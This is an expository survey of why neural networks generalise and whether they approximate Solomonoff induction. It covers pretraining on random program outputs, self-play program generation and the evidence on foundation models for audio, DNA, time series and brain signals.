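The case that SGD mostly samples from the prior is good for small classifiers but much weaker for large language models. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the variance of trained networks' weights was a tenth or less of what the calculations had assumed. With the measured values, the theorem's limit on the error rose above 50 per cent, which makes it useless. The researchers suggest that SGD may be biased towards better solutions than random drawing would find. Infinitely wide networks of the usual kind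 also cannot learn new features, meaning that their intermediate layers do not adapt to the data. Mingard and colleagues think that biases from the training method probably account for much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4. This fits with experiments by Goldblum and colleagues, in which untrained GPT-2 models had only a slight preference for repetition in strings of 100 symbols, while trained ones had a strong preference.

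### Why simple functions take up more room

One explanation is that simple functions leave most of a large network's weights free. In a network with 100 inputs, a single layer of 1,000 ReLU units and one output, each unit has 102 weights: one for each input, its constant and its output weight. Suppose each weight takes one of 16 values at random, one of which is zero, and that some function can be computed by ten units whose 1,020 weights have particular values. The other 990 units have no effect if their output weights are zero, and their remaining 99,990 weights can be anything. Only 2,010 weights are constrained, so the function has a probability of at least 16^−2,010, or 2^−8,040. If all 102,000 weights needed particular values, the probability would be 2^−408,000. With 100,000 yes-or-no examples of such a function, the theorem above limits the average error to less than 6 per cent.

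*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo et al., 2024) proves that if a narrow network could have produced the training labels, a random wide network that fits them will usually generalise well. The number of examples required depends mainly on the size of the narrow network. The proof assumes that the narrow network gets every label right, and it covers networks whose weights are drawn at random, not those trained by SGD. A "simple" function here is one that needs few units, which is different from one with a short program. A program of a few lines can run for a million steps, and a network may need a great many units to reproduce the result.

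*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) studies ResNets, networks in which each layer adds a correction to its input. It defines a norm, a weighted sum of the sizes of a network's weights, and relates it to the size of the smallest circuit that approximates the same function. The upper and lower bounds in this relation nearly match, so keeping the norm small amounts to looking for a small circuit. The result applies to functions so hard to approximate that the circuit grows faster than 1/ε² as the permitted error ε shrinks. The paper does not show that ordinary training minimises this norm. Circuit size is also closer to a count of operations than to the length of a program.

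Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, describes the volume of good settings more precisely. Suppose a model multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the correct output is always 0. The model is accurate if either weight is close to zero, so the good settings form a cross along the two axes. As the permitted squared error ε shrinks, the area of the cross shrinks roughly as ε^(1/2). If both weights had to be close to particular values, the area would shrink as ε. The exponent is called the learning coefficient, λ. In models where each function has only one setting, λ is half the number of parameters, but in neural networks it can be much lower.

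For *n* examples, a Bayesian learner's total log loss exceeds that of the best setting by about λ log *n*. If λ is 500, each doubling of the data adds about 500 bits to this excess, and if λ is 50, about 50 bits. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect this quantity to Solomonoff's distribution. They construct a single program that picks a random setting of a model's parameters and generates data from it, specifying the setting more precisely as the data grow. Rounding the parameters changes the log-probability of example *t* by at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, so the program's probability for any data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian learner's. Since the program is part of Solomonoff's mixture,

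−log M(Xⁿ) ≤ nLₙ + λ log n − (k − 1) log log n + a constant,

where Xⁿ is the data, Lₙ is the average loss of the best setting, and *k* is a whole number that depends on the shape of the good region. In the example of the cross, *k* is 2.

The result requires a bounded set of parameters, a computable prior, probabilities that stay above some fixed minimum, and examples drawn independently from one source. It shows that Solomonoff's predictor does nearly as well as the Bayesian network or better, but not that the network comes close to Solomonoff's predictor. Similar reasoning would apply to a poor model.

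Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, considers the opposite direction. He studies an ideal Bayesian learner that starts with a uniform prior over a box of possible weights. For any setting w* in the box and any tolerance ε, its expected loss on N labels is at most

(loss of w*) + Nε + C,

where C is −log₂ of the fraction of the box in which the network's log-probabilities stay within ε bits of those of w* on every possible input. If one setting in 2^1,000 qualifies, C is 1,000 bits. This is the regret bound for mixtures again, with a region of weights in place of a program. It holds even if later inputs come from a different source, but the settings have to agree on every input, not just on typical ones.

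For the network to rival a version of Solomonoff induction with limited time and memory, every program that runs within those limits would need a region of weights that imitates it, and C for that region would have to be close to the program's length. Bushnaq thinks this condition probably fails for arbitrary architectures. He tried and failed to prove it for transformers that write out intermediate steps, although these can simulate a universal machine with limited resources. Even if a network can run every program, some short programs may still occupy far too little of its weight space.

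### One compressor or a universal standard

Mingard and colleagues see a possible link between their networks and Solomonoff induction, since both keep every hypothesis and give simpler ones exponentially more weight. Sterkenburg finds the measured bias interesting but objects to treating it as a stand-in for Solomonoff's prior. He argues that every predictor has a simplicity bias in some language, and this applies to these networks too. Their bias happens to be toward functions that compress well with a method similar to Lempel–Ziv.

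The researchers did not design the compressor to fit their results, which counts in their favour. The Lempel–Ziv measure dates from 1976, and their results might not have matched it. Mingard and colleagues also claim only a possible link, which they say may turn out to be superficial.

However, the known differences support Sterkenburg. A Lempel–Ziv program finds repetition but treats the binary digits of π as random, although a short program can print them. Valle Pérez and colleagues expect that neural networks will not predict a good pseudorandom number generator, whereas Solomonoff's predictor would eventually learn to do so. Strings of 128 bits are also too short to settle the question, because at that length the choice of universal machine can outweigh any real difference in complexity.

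### Simple or insensitive?

The networks might instead prefer functions whose output seldom changes when one input changes. For the function that copies its last input, only one in seven such changes affects the output, compared with about half for a random function. Parity, the function that outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, has a very short description, but every change to a single input reverses its output. In an ordinary wide network with random weights, similar inputs tend to give similar outputs, so parity should be much rarer than expected from its short description, which the upper bound on P(f) permits.

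Valle Pérez and colleagues found that two measures based on sensitivity also predicted which functions were common. They ruled out one simpler explanation, that networks only favour functions whose outputs are mostly 0s or mostly 1s. Among targets with equal numbers of each, networks still made fewer errors on the less complex ones, whether complexity was measured by Lempel–Ziv or by a measure based on sensitivity. The result therefore does not show which kind of simplicity the networks prefer.

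They also suggest that the bias reflects a deeper kind of simplicity than Lempel–Ziv compression can detect, because the networks beat chance even on some targets with the highest possible Lempel–Ziv complexity. This is weak evidence, since they generated those targets from random networks of the same kind, and a learner should do well on functions drawn from its own prior, whatever that prior favours. The networks did no better than chance on truly random targets.

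### Simple rules that are wrong

A preference for simplicity can also lead a network to the wrong rule. If every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass, a network may learn to detect green backgrounds, because that is easier than recognising cows. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that difficult problems are unlikely to have trivial solutions, so people should be suspicious of a simple solution that appears to work. Success on held-out examples is little reassurance, because the same shortcut may work on them too. The paper proposes using a small network to detect shortcuts. If the small network can solve a supposedly hard problem, the data probably contain a shortcut.

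Mingard and colleagues treat shortcuts as separate from the question they study, which is why large networks generalise at all. That is reasonable for their experiments, where the training and test examples come from the same source. It gives less support to the claim that networks find the rules behind their data, because the simplest rule that fits may not be the one that produced the data. Solomonoff's predictor could also rely on the green background at first, but it would stop relying on it after enough photographs of cows on sand. A network with fixed weights can correct the mistake only through in-context learning.

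## Networks trained on the outputs of random programs

Nobody has shown that an untrained network's preference for simple functions matches Solomonoff's weighting of programs, so engineers can try to supply that weighting through the training data. They run random programs, train a network to predict their outputs, and then test it on data from other sources.

### Learning a mixture from samples

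The mixture of three programs from the account of Solomonoff induction shows why this might work. Half of its sequences are all 0s, a quarter alternate between 0 and 1, and a quarter are coin tosses. Suppose a network trains on 6,400 of these sequences. All 1,600 alternating sequences begin 0101, and so do about 100 of the 1,600 coin-toss sequences. The next symbol is 0 in all of the alternating sequences and in about 50 of those 100 coin-toss sequences, or about 1,650 of the 1,700 in total. The network's log loss at this point is lowest if it gives 0 a probability of 1,650/1,700, or 33/34, which is the same probability that Bayes' rule gave for the mixture.

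The training data does not identify the program that produced each sequence, and nothing in the network's design refers to Bayes' rule. Training moves the network towards Bayesian predictions because they have the lowest average log loss on sequences from many sources. After training, the network adapts to each new sequence by in-context learning. Researchers call this amortised prediction because the work of comparing hypotheses happens once, during training, and each later prediction takes only a single pass through the network.

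Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, extended the idea from a few sources to all programs. If a universal machine runs on random bits, the probability that its output begins with x is M(x), by definition. Anyone can therefore draw samples from Solomonoff's distribution, even though no computer can calculate it. In practice there are still three obstacles: there are infinitely many programs, some run forever without printing, and some outputs never end. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore limited the program length to L bits, the running time to s steps and the output to n symbols. For any x of up to n symbols, the samples then follow

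M_{s,L,n}(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum covers every program p of at most L bits whose output within s steps begins with x, and |p| is the program's length.

As the three limits and the number of samples grow, the frequencies in the data converge to M. A network trained on the data will also converge to M if it can represent the distribution and training finds the right weights. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. A network that only approximates the mixture has a weaker guarantee. Putnam's argument also applies to the network at every stage of training.

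The number of samples is a more immediate problem. If coin tosses choose the program, a particular 40-bit program comes up about once in a trillion attempts. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that drawing programs from a different distribution still gives Solomonoff's mixture, but for another universal machine, as long as the distribution is computable, gives every finite program some probability, and gives less and less to longer ones. In their own programming language, a better distribution raised the yield of interesting programs 137-fold. Engineers can therefore favour useful programs without losing universality, but in doing so they choose the universal machine, with the arbitrariness that involves.

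### The first experiments

The programs were written in BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions for moving along a row of memory cells, adding or subtracting 1, jumping and printing. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. The researchers trained transformers, simple recurrent networks, recurrent networks with a stack or a tape attached, and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks designed to retain information for longer. They trained each type in three sizes, and each network saw 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences.

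Nobody can calculate the ideal predictions for program outputs, so the researchers also trained networks on data from variable-order Markov sources, for which the ideal predictions can be calculated. In such a source, the probability of the next symbol depends on the few symbols before it, and how many of them matter varies with the context. A method called context tree weighting computes the exact Bayesian mixture over these sources. The largest transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came close. This is good evidence that training on log loss can produce a Bayesian mixture over a large class of sources. But that class is far smaller than the class of all programs, and it excludes even sources that have to count open brackets.

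The researchers compared each network's log loss on a program's output with the length of that program, after removing redundant instructions. Every network's loss was lower than this length. A good imitation of Solomonoff induction has to pass this test, but passing does not prove much, because Solomonoff's mixture of programs gives a sequence at least as much weight as any single program that prints it, and usually more.

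The networks trained on program outputs transferred only modestly to other data. On 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, the transformers were slightly more accurate than random guessing. The LSTMs transferred best to the Markov sources.

The networks failed more clearly on longer sequences. When the researchers tested them on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers did badly even on the kind of source they had predicted almost perfectly at 256. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, suggest that the transformers' design may be at fault. They used a fixed code for each position, and training never included the codes for positions beyond 256. A design that encodes the distance between symbols might avoid this problem. So far, the experiment supports the theory only for sequences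 no longer than those in training.

### From random computation to real data

The next question was whether this training would help with real-world data. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) replaced the random programs with random neural networks. He gave an LSTM random weights, fed it a string of random characters and recorded its output. Random characters have no pattern to learn, but the LSTM's output repeats certain characters and combinations, so it is partly predictable. He then passed some outputs through more random LSTMs, each of which could add more structure.

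Bloem proved that, for a suitable class of networks, repeating this step *n* + 2 times gives a distribution that includes everything a universal machine can print in *n* steps. But the universal machine's share of the distribution shrinks exponentially with *n*, so the theorem does not give a fixed regret bound against all programs.

He trained transformers on about 20 million of these strings, each 512 characters long, then, without further training, tested them on Wikipedia, a German book and two collections of computer code. Guessing uniformly among the 256 possible characters would give a loss of 8 bits per character. The transformers did much better, and larger ones did better than smaller ones. They also beat a Markov model that used the same stretch of text to estimate how often each character follows the five or fewer before it. The real text and code therefore share some structure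 with the output of random networks, and part of that structure is more complicated than short-range character frequencies.

On most of the artificial tests, however, the Markov model predicted better than the transformers. One test was a sequence of blocks, each made of six random bits followed by the same six in reverse. An ideal predictor would lose an average of half a bit per character, since the second half of each block is determined by the first, but the transformers did not learn the rule. Bloem concedes that calling his method universal is "a slight overstatement", because a truly universal model would have no trouble with such tasks.

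Bloem also trained one network further on Wikipedia and another on the source code of the Linux operating system. They needed about a million fewer examples to reach the level of a network that started from random weights. That figure excludes the 20 million artificial examples they had already trained on, which are worthwhile only if many later tasks benefit from the same training. Random LSTMs produced better training data than BrainPhoque programs with similar computing time. He suggests that this is because graphics processors run LSTMs more efficiently, or because the LSTMs' bias happens to suit natural language.

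### A generator that chooses the programs

A network learns little from most randomly sampled programs. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) used a second network to look for useful ones. Both networks are transformers that start from random weights. The generator writes programs, a universal machine runs them, and the learner trains to predict the output bytes (whole numbers from 0 to 255).

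The programming language resembles BrainPhoque, with ten extra symbols for common operations. For example, the program `+[.++]` adds 1 to a memory cell, then repeatedly prints the cell and adds 2, which gives 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Arithmetic wraps round at 256, so the cell stays odd, never returns to zero, and the loop never ends. Programs can also read random bytes, so they can imitate partly random sources. Any string of symbols will run, and limits on time and memory stop programs that would go on forever.

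The generator learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a network more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward. Rewarding programs for being hard to predict would have failed, because a program can be hard to predict just by printing random bytes. Cowsik and colleagues instead compared the changes in weights that a program's output called for with the changes the learner had made since the halfway point of training so far. The reward was

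r = | Σᵢ gᵢ aᵢ dᵢ |,

where gᵢ shows how the loss on the program's output responds to weight *i*, dᵢ is the change in that weight since the halfway point, and aᵢ is a scaling factor taken from the training method.

Suppose there are two weights, both scaling factors are 1, and the learner has recently changed the first weight by 3 and left the second unchanged. A program with g = (2, 0) earns a reward of 6. A program with g = (0, 5) earns nothing, although the learner predicts it poorly. If the learner has already mastered a program, both values of g are close to zero and the reward is small. The generator therefore tends to produce programs that the learner has not mastered but that resemble what it has been able to learn. A penalty keeps the generator from moving too far from the original distribution, in which shorter programs are more likely.

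The researchers chose this formula after trying several at a small scale. With networks of one million weights, they compared the result of self-play with training on uniformly random programs, using bits per byte as the measure of loss:

| Test data | Random programs | Self-play |
|---|---:|---:|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.34 |
| C source code | 7.92 | 4.16 |
| Formal proofs | 7.39 | 3.38 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 2.20 |
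| Photographs | 7.83 | 5.96 |
| Speech | 3.93 | 2.27 |
| DNA | 3.02 | 2.29 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

The learner never trained on any of these data sets. Its loss on random bytes is almost the minimum possible, so it rarely predicts patterns that are not there. When the researchers shuffled the rewards among the programs, the loss on web text rose from 5.34 to 5.96, which indicates that the reward identifies useful programs.

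Some of the gains are less impressive than they look. The DNA file uses only eight of the 256 byte values, for four bases in upper and lower case, so a predictor using only this fact would reduce the loss from 8 bits to 3. Upper and lower case also come in long runs, and a predictor could get close to 2 bits by using that too, with no other information about DNA. For English text, a predictor using only the frequency of each character would need between 4 and 5 bits, which is better than the small learner's loss.

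### How the loss falls with computation

For their main result, Cowsik and colleagues trained larger networks for longer and measured how the loss fell with the computation C spent on self-play. On each kind of data, the best results closely followed

L(C) = E + A C^(−α),

where E is a floor that more computation will not lower, and A and α are constants fitted to the data. This is a power law. For web text α was 0.123, so ten times as much computation removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor. Other researchers who trained directly on text had found exponents between 0.048 and 0.099, which correspond to reductions of about 10 to 20 per cent. The exponents for pictures, speech and computer code were also broadly similar to those for direct training, while the one for DNA was far higher.

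The exponent describes how quickly each method's loss approaches its own floor, so two methods with similar exponents can have different losses. The floor for self-play should be higher because the learner has never seen the kind of data it is tested on. A network that starts out worse can also improve faster for that reason alone.

Training on a fixed distribution of random programs improved the loss much more slowly. Both methods could in principle use every program in the language, so universality cannot explain the difference. Among 164 million random programs, the researchers found 1,526 that printed arithmetic sequences like the odd numbers above, but none that printed geometric, quadratic or cubic sequences, or sequences of the Fibonacci type, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The generator, which produced about a thousand new programs per round, had produced all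 of these by round 512. The random sample contained as many programs as about 160,000 rounds.

Cowsik and colleagues also trained networks on strings from random grammars. Each grammar starts with one symbol and repeatedly replaces symbols with short strings, which produces the nested structure typical of sentences and computer code. On text and code, these networks did better than networks trained by self-play, but they did much worse on images, music and speech. Inductive biases usually work this way, helping with the signals they suit. Training on programs helped with a wider range of signals.

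The self-play learner could also learn new rules from examples in its input. After enough examples, it made almost no errors when reversing strings, following the operations of a stack or looking up entries in a list. When adding two numbers modulo 256, it first copied earlier numbers, then its predictions became less confident. After about four examples it started to get the last four binary digits of the sum right, and after eight it got the first four right too. The grammar-trained network did well at looking up entries but poorly at most other tasks, and the one trained on a fixed distribution of programs showed little ability to learn from examples.

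The generator's programs also improved during training. New learners did better on text, sound and images when they trained on collections that included its later programs. Those collections also scored higher on epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract. The researchers then trained networks on real data. A network that started from self-play needed 320 million bytes of environmental sound to finish learning, compared with 496 million for one that started from random weights. For photographs, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. The difference in final loss was much smaller, and the byte counts exclude self-play.

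All the networks had fewer than 25 million weights, and each could process at most 4,096 bytes at a time. Frontier language models are thousands of times larger, so the power law might not continue at their scale. Many of the test records were only 255 bytes long, which is 16 milliseconds of speech sampled 16,000 times a second. Predicting the next few points of a wave in so short a clip is very different from recognising words.

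The title's "zero data" is also not quite accurate. The learner never trained on real data, but the researchers chose settings such as the learning rate by measuring the loss on some web text and DNA. This probably matters least for images and music, which played no part in the choice.

### Universal structure and particular facts

A learner that has never seen English cannot know that Paris is in France, or even that *u* usually follows *q*, but it can know that if one symbol has always followed another so far, it will probably do so again. Cowsik and colleagues call facts about a particular world, language or data set contingent information. They use the term universal predictive structure for patterns that many sources share, such as copying, recursion and the nesting of one part within another.

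They propose that the loss depends on both:

L = E + A/N^α + B/F^β + C/U^γ,

where N is the size of the network, F the amount of contingent information it has received, U the amount of universal structure, and E the loss that no learner could avoid. A, B, C and the exponents are constants. In self-play F stays fixed, so the term B/F^β becomes part of the floor and only U can grow. Training on ordinary text increases both F and U, and the loss then falls at a rate set by whichever of the last two terms shrinks more slowly.

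Cowsik and colleagues cautiously suggest, based on the similar exponents, that universal structure accounts for an important part of what language models gain from more data. The evidence is indirect. The formula gives a power law for self-play only because they assume that U grows as a power of training time. Nobody has measured F or U separately, and two different processes can have similar exponents by coincidence. The experiments with real data are stronger evidence that the two kinds of information are at least partly separable, since a single self-play network gave a head start on text, photographs and sound.

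By the no-free-lunch theorem, a preference for repetition or recursion helps prediction on some signals only by hurting it on others, so the word "universal" needs a qualification here too. Bloem answers that the theorem no longer applies if we assume that some computation, possibly with random input, generated the data. This very broad assumption is enough for a regret bound, but it doesn't guarantee that the patterns common in short programs for one machine are also common in nature, so the improvement on photographs and speech is an empirical finding about those signals.

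### Are language models Solomonoff inductors?

Ordinary language models train on text written by people, not on program outputs, but some researchers think they still approximate Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya and colleagues remark that one could see the models' in-context learning as a sign of "a rough approximation". Young and Witbrock go further and hypothesize that transformers approximate it better than any other existing prediction method.

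One of Young and Witbrock's arguments is that transformers can simulate any Turing machine. They suggest that a network might contain a mixture of such machines if its weights were an average of the weights that simulate each one. But averaging weights does not generally average predictions. For example, a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂ returns the input unchanged when both weights are 1 and when both are −1. Averaging these two settings makes both weights 0, so the output is always 0. Young and Witbrock also acknowledge that a network has no room to keep track of what an unlimited number of machines are doing.

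They also cite the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large random network contains small parts that would learn a task well by themselves. Training might strengthen the relevant parts, much as Bayes' rule raises the weight of successful programs. The resemblance is loose, because Solomonoff's mixture gives each program a particular weight and updates it by a particular rule, and the existence of good parts does not show that training does either.

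Young and Witbrock offer weaker versions of their hypothesis because of results such as the transformers' failure on longer sequences. A transformer might be a mixture of finite-state machines, or a Solomonoff predictor with limited memory. These versions fit the experiments better, and the match with context tree weighting supports a mixture over simple sources. But they lack the guarantee that made Solomonoff induction attractive, since a mixture over simple machines has no regret bound against the programs it leaves out.

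Wan and Mei (2025) make a more mathematical case in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*. The main critics of this view, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), describe the construction in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. In their account, a language model can compress a string by arithmetic coding, the division of intervals explained at the start. The compressed string, together with the model and a decoder, is a program that prints the original. Different random seeds give a family of such programs. The sum of their weights, M̄(x), is never more than M(x), because M(x) includes the weights of all programs that print x. Training lowers the model's log loss, which shortens the compressed strings and so raises M̄(x).

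This is correct, but a lower bound can rise and still be far from the true value. Consider the first million binary digits of π and a model that treats them as coin tosses. Its programs for these digits are at least a million bits long. A program that calculates π might need only a few thousand bits, so M is larger than M̄ by a factor of more than 2^900,000. The model also gives each new digit a probability of 1/2, while Solomonoff's predictor would by then be almost certain of it. According to Zenil and colleagues, a later version of Wan and Mei's work explicitly assumes that M̄ is close to M, which is the point in dispute. The construction also works for any compressor, including bzip2, so it is not specific to language models.

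Zenil and colleagues' argument starts from the training objective. Log loss measures how well a network predicts its training data, whatever the data are, and has no term that favors shorter programs. If a trained network behaves like Solomonoff's predictor, the reason must therefore lie in the data, the architecture or the training method. In Grau-Moya's experiments, the reason was the data, which random programs had generated.

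The argument refutes the claim that log loss alone leads to Solomonoff induction. It doesn't establish what a particular network has learned, as Zenil and colleagues acknowledge. With limited data, many functions have almost the same loss, and the network's inductive bias helps determine which one training finds. A bias towards short programs could therefore come from the network itself, although the experiments on untrained networks found a bias towards a more restricted kind of simplicity.

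To test actual models, Zenil and colleagues used measurements from a companion study of 26 language models with between 0.8 and 35 billion parameters. The models predicted sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The researchers compared them with a mixture of 177,591 simple rules, such as "repeat 01", which gave more weight to rules with shorter descriptions, and with a counting code, which predicts each digit only from how often it has occurred. A mixture that gives the counting code a weight of 0.1 never uses more than log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits beyond what the code uses. After 24 digits of each model's worst sequence, the best language model had used 4.5 bits more than the counting code, the median model 36.5 more and the worst model 128 more. The worst model's excess averages over 5 bits per digit, so it must have repeatedly made confident predictions that were wrong.

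These results show that many language models predict simple digit sequences badly in this format, but the limit of 3.32 bits is not a fair test of Solomonoff induction, because it follows from the weight of 0.1 that the researchers chose. In Solomonoff's mixture, the weight of the counting code depends on the length of its program. If the program were 50 bits long, the mixture's loss relative to that code could reach 50 bits. Longer sequences are more informative, because a mixture's loss relative to any of its members must eventually stop growing. Over 256 digits, the three models nearest the limit settled at a loss of between about 7 and 13 bits, while the loss of three others kept growing. This is some evidence against the claim for the latter three, though 256 digits are too few to rule out a larger constant.

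They also tested whether a model's predictions could come from any mixture of the 177,591 rules. They rejected this in 80 of 91 cases, and the measurements in the rest were too noisy to tell. But Solomonoff's predictor would also fail this test, since it gives some probability to programs outside the list. Zenil and colleagues ignored any probability a model gave to outputs other than the three digits, which was as much as 83 per cent for one model. Adding spaces between the digits also reversed some of the comparisons between models.

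They also gave a small transformer 16 bits of a sequence and had it predict the next 64. It was right 54 per cent of the time, while an average over all the candidate programs that fitted the 16 bits was right 75 per cent of the time. The comparison favours the programs, because the candidates always included the one that had generated the sequence, while the transformer had only the 16 bits to learn from. When the researchers gave shorter programs more weight, as Solomonoff would, the average's accuracy fell to 65 per cent.

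Zenil and colleagues recommend a better test, which compares sequences that look equally random to statistical methods but come from programs of different lengths. The addition task of Cowsik and colleagues partly does this, because a short rule determines every answer but the frequencies of the numbers do not reveal it. After training on the outputs of programs rather than human text, their network learned the rule from a few examples.

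## One kind of learner on text, images, sound, DNA and time series

Most networks train on real data, not on the outputs of random programs. Engineers have used similar networks for text, photographs, sound, DNA and brain recordings, and people often point to these successes as evidence that neural networks are general learners. The successes bear on three separate claims:

- One architecture, or arrangement of units and layers, can learn each kind of signal if engineers train a new network on each.
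- One trained network can handle several kinds of signal.
- Training on one kind of signal helps with another kind.

A network that learned English from English text is evidence only that its architecture suits English. The claim that training carries over between kinds of signal comes closest to universal induction, because Solomonoff's predictor needs no earlier training on a new kind of data.

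### A separate network for each kind of signal

The log loss of language models falls along a power law as the network, the data and the computation grow. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan and colleagues trained transformers on images, video, captioned images and mathematical problems, and in each case the loss fell along a power law towards a floor. According to *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024), the scaling laws of language models inspired much of the later work on image generation. OpenAI found similar curves for proteins while developing GPT-4b micro, a model for protein design.

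These curves let engineers predict how much enlarging a network will improve it, but the larger network may still perform poorly. OpenAI warns that computer-based tests of protein models are often of limited value, because a model that scores better may not be more useful in the laboratory.

Comparing a network with the best specialised method is a harder test. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, images or audio as raw bytes. They used each network to compress one gigabyte of the same kind of data from a different collection, and counted the network's weights in the compressed size. The networks beat the general-purpose programs gzip and LZMA2, as well as PNG and JPEG-XL on images and FLAC on audio. The best network reduced the audio file to 49 per cent of its original size, compared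 with 54 per cent for FLAC. This is good evidence that one architecture can learn three very different kinds of signal, though the networks took far longer to run than the standard programs.

The advantage on sound depends on how finely the recording measures it. Each measurement takes 8 bits in low-quality audio, 16 on a CD and often 24 in a studio. Long, Novack and Donahue (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, trained transformers on music, speech, birdsong and sound effects. On average, the transformers' compression ratio (original size divided by compressed size) was 217 per cent higher than FLAC's at 8 bits, 18 per cent higher at 16 bits and 9 per cent lower at 24 bits. The researchers suggest that the lowest bits of a 24-bit recording are largely inaudible noise, which FLAC may already store almost as compactly as possible.

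Success on images does not depend on one particular architecture either. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) compares a convolutional network with a transformer on microscope images of cells. Their accuracy was similar when both started from random weights. Pretraining, which means training on other data before the task itself, made more difference than the choice between the two architectures. It raised the convolutional network's accuracy from 88.0 to 91.4 per cent and improved the transformer too.

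### DNA

DNA looks like a natural subject for language models, since it is already a string of letters. In *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026) compared DNA with text by training identical transformers on plant genomes and on Wikipedia. Each network had 90 million weights and trained on about five billion tokens (the units into which the data is split), learning to fill in hidden tokens from a list of 4,096.

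A prediction that spreads its probability evenly over 4,096 tokens has an uncertainty of 12 bits, the maximum. The text networks' predictions averaged more than 10 bits below this, leaving less than 2 bits. When each token was a block of six DNA bases, the reduction was less than 1 bit, so the DNA networks had learned little that helped them guess the hidden bases.

The DNA networks' internal codes for tokens were also less stable than the text networks'. The researchers trained five networks on each kind of data, with the same examples in the same order but different random starting weights. Two text networks agreed on which token was most similar to a given one 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for two DNA networks. Rochkoulets and colleagues conclude that training on DNA sequences alone may not produce broadly useful models.

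If most of a genome is close to unpredictable, a network should give nearly even probabilities, so these figures do not show that the networks missed anything. A network could also predict most bases badly and still learn to recognise the short stretches that control genes. Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026), in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, tested for this ability with 57 classification tasks, including finding where cells start reading a gene.

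Their baseline discards almost all information about the order of the bases. It counts how often each of the 4,096 possible strings of six bases occurs in a sequence, and a standard classifier predicts the answer from the counts. They also gave the same type of classifier the output of each of five pretrained DNA models, with the models' weights fixed, and tried combining each model's output with the counts.

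| DNA model | Tasks where the counts beat the model | Tasks where adding the model to the counts helped |
|---|---:|---:|
| NTv3 | 13 | 46 |
| Caduceus | 26 | 35 |
| HyenaDNA | 40 | 18 |
| DNABERT-2 | 44 | 18 |
| Evo2-1B | 52 | 8 |

For three of the five models, simple counting usually did better than the network. NTv3 is an exception. Civale and colleagues shuffled the sequences without changing any of the six-base counts, then retrained the classifier. NTv3's scores fell on 53 of the 57 tasks, so its output contains useful information about the order of bases over longer stretches.

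The experiment did not adapt the models' weights to each task, though doing so might have helped the weaker models. The test sequences may also overlap with the training sequences, because the researchers kept the benchmark's original data split.

Rochkoulets and colleagues cite work in which small models trained for a single task often beat the large pretrained ones. But *Revisiting Convolution Architecture in the Realm of DNA Foundation Models* (2025) reports that two older models of this kind, Basenji and LegNet, did well on some tasks and were less consistent across a whole benchmark. A pretrained model may therefore be the better choice for someone with many different questions about DNA, even if a specialised model would answer one of them better. According to *GenomeQA* (2026), the strong DNA models all depend on training or substantial adaptation on DNA itself, so their success does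 not count as transfer from language.

### Time series and brain signals

A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as hourly temperatures or a heart trace. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) measures how much pretraining contributes by comparing seven pretrained models with copies that have random weights. Over 183 comparisons, pretraining raised accuracy by an average of 2.58 percentage points. It helped in 127 cases and hurt in 53, with three ties. After a correction for testing several models, the gain was statistically significant for only one model, NuTime. Larger models did not benefit more. In the MOMENT family, pretraining added 2.29 points for the small version and 1.76 for the large one.

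A gain of two or three points is useful, but most of the accuracy must have come without pretraining. A network with random weights still combines a signal's values in many different ways, and a classifier can learn to use the informative combinations. A pretrained model's high score therefore cannot show what it learned from pretraining unless someone also tests an untrained copy.

In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) added this control for electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They compared five public models and one of their own with a simple baseline, band power, which measures the strength of the signal in five frequency ranges at each electrode. With the networks' weights fixed, untrained copies matched or beat half of the pretrained models at recognising sleep stages and emotions.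 No model beat band power at recognising emotions or imagined movements.

The models did better when the researchers trained all the models' weights on each task. The best model clearly beat band power on three of the five main benchmarks. But on a test with four imagined movements, the best model was right 35 per cent of the time and band power at least 48 per cent. Jeon and colleagues also compared each pretrained model with a copy fully trained from random weights. The gain from pretraining was more than twice the variation between repeated runs in only 5 of 30 cases.

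A network has many layers, and a researcher can feed the output of any of them to the classifier. Researchers commonly reported the layer with the best score on the test data, which made the models look better than they were. This raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average, and by 0.191 in one case, on a scale from 0 to 1. But Jeon and colleagues may have underestimated some models, because they used one training schedule for all of them instead of tuning each individually.

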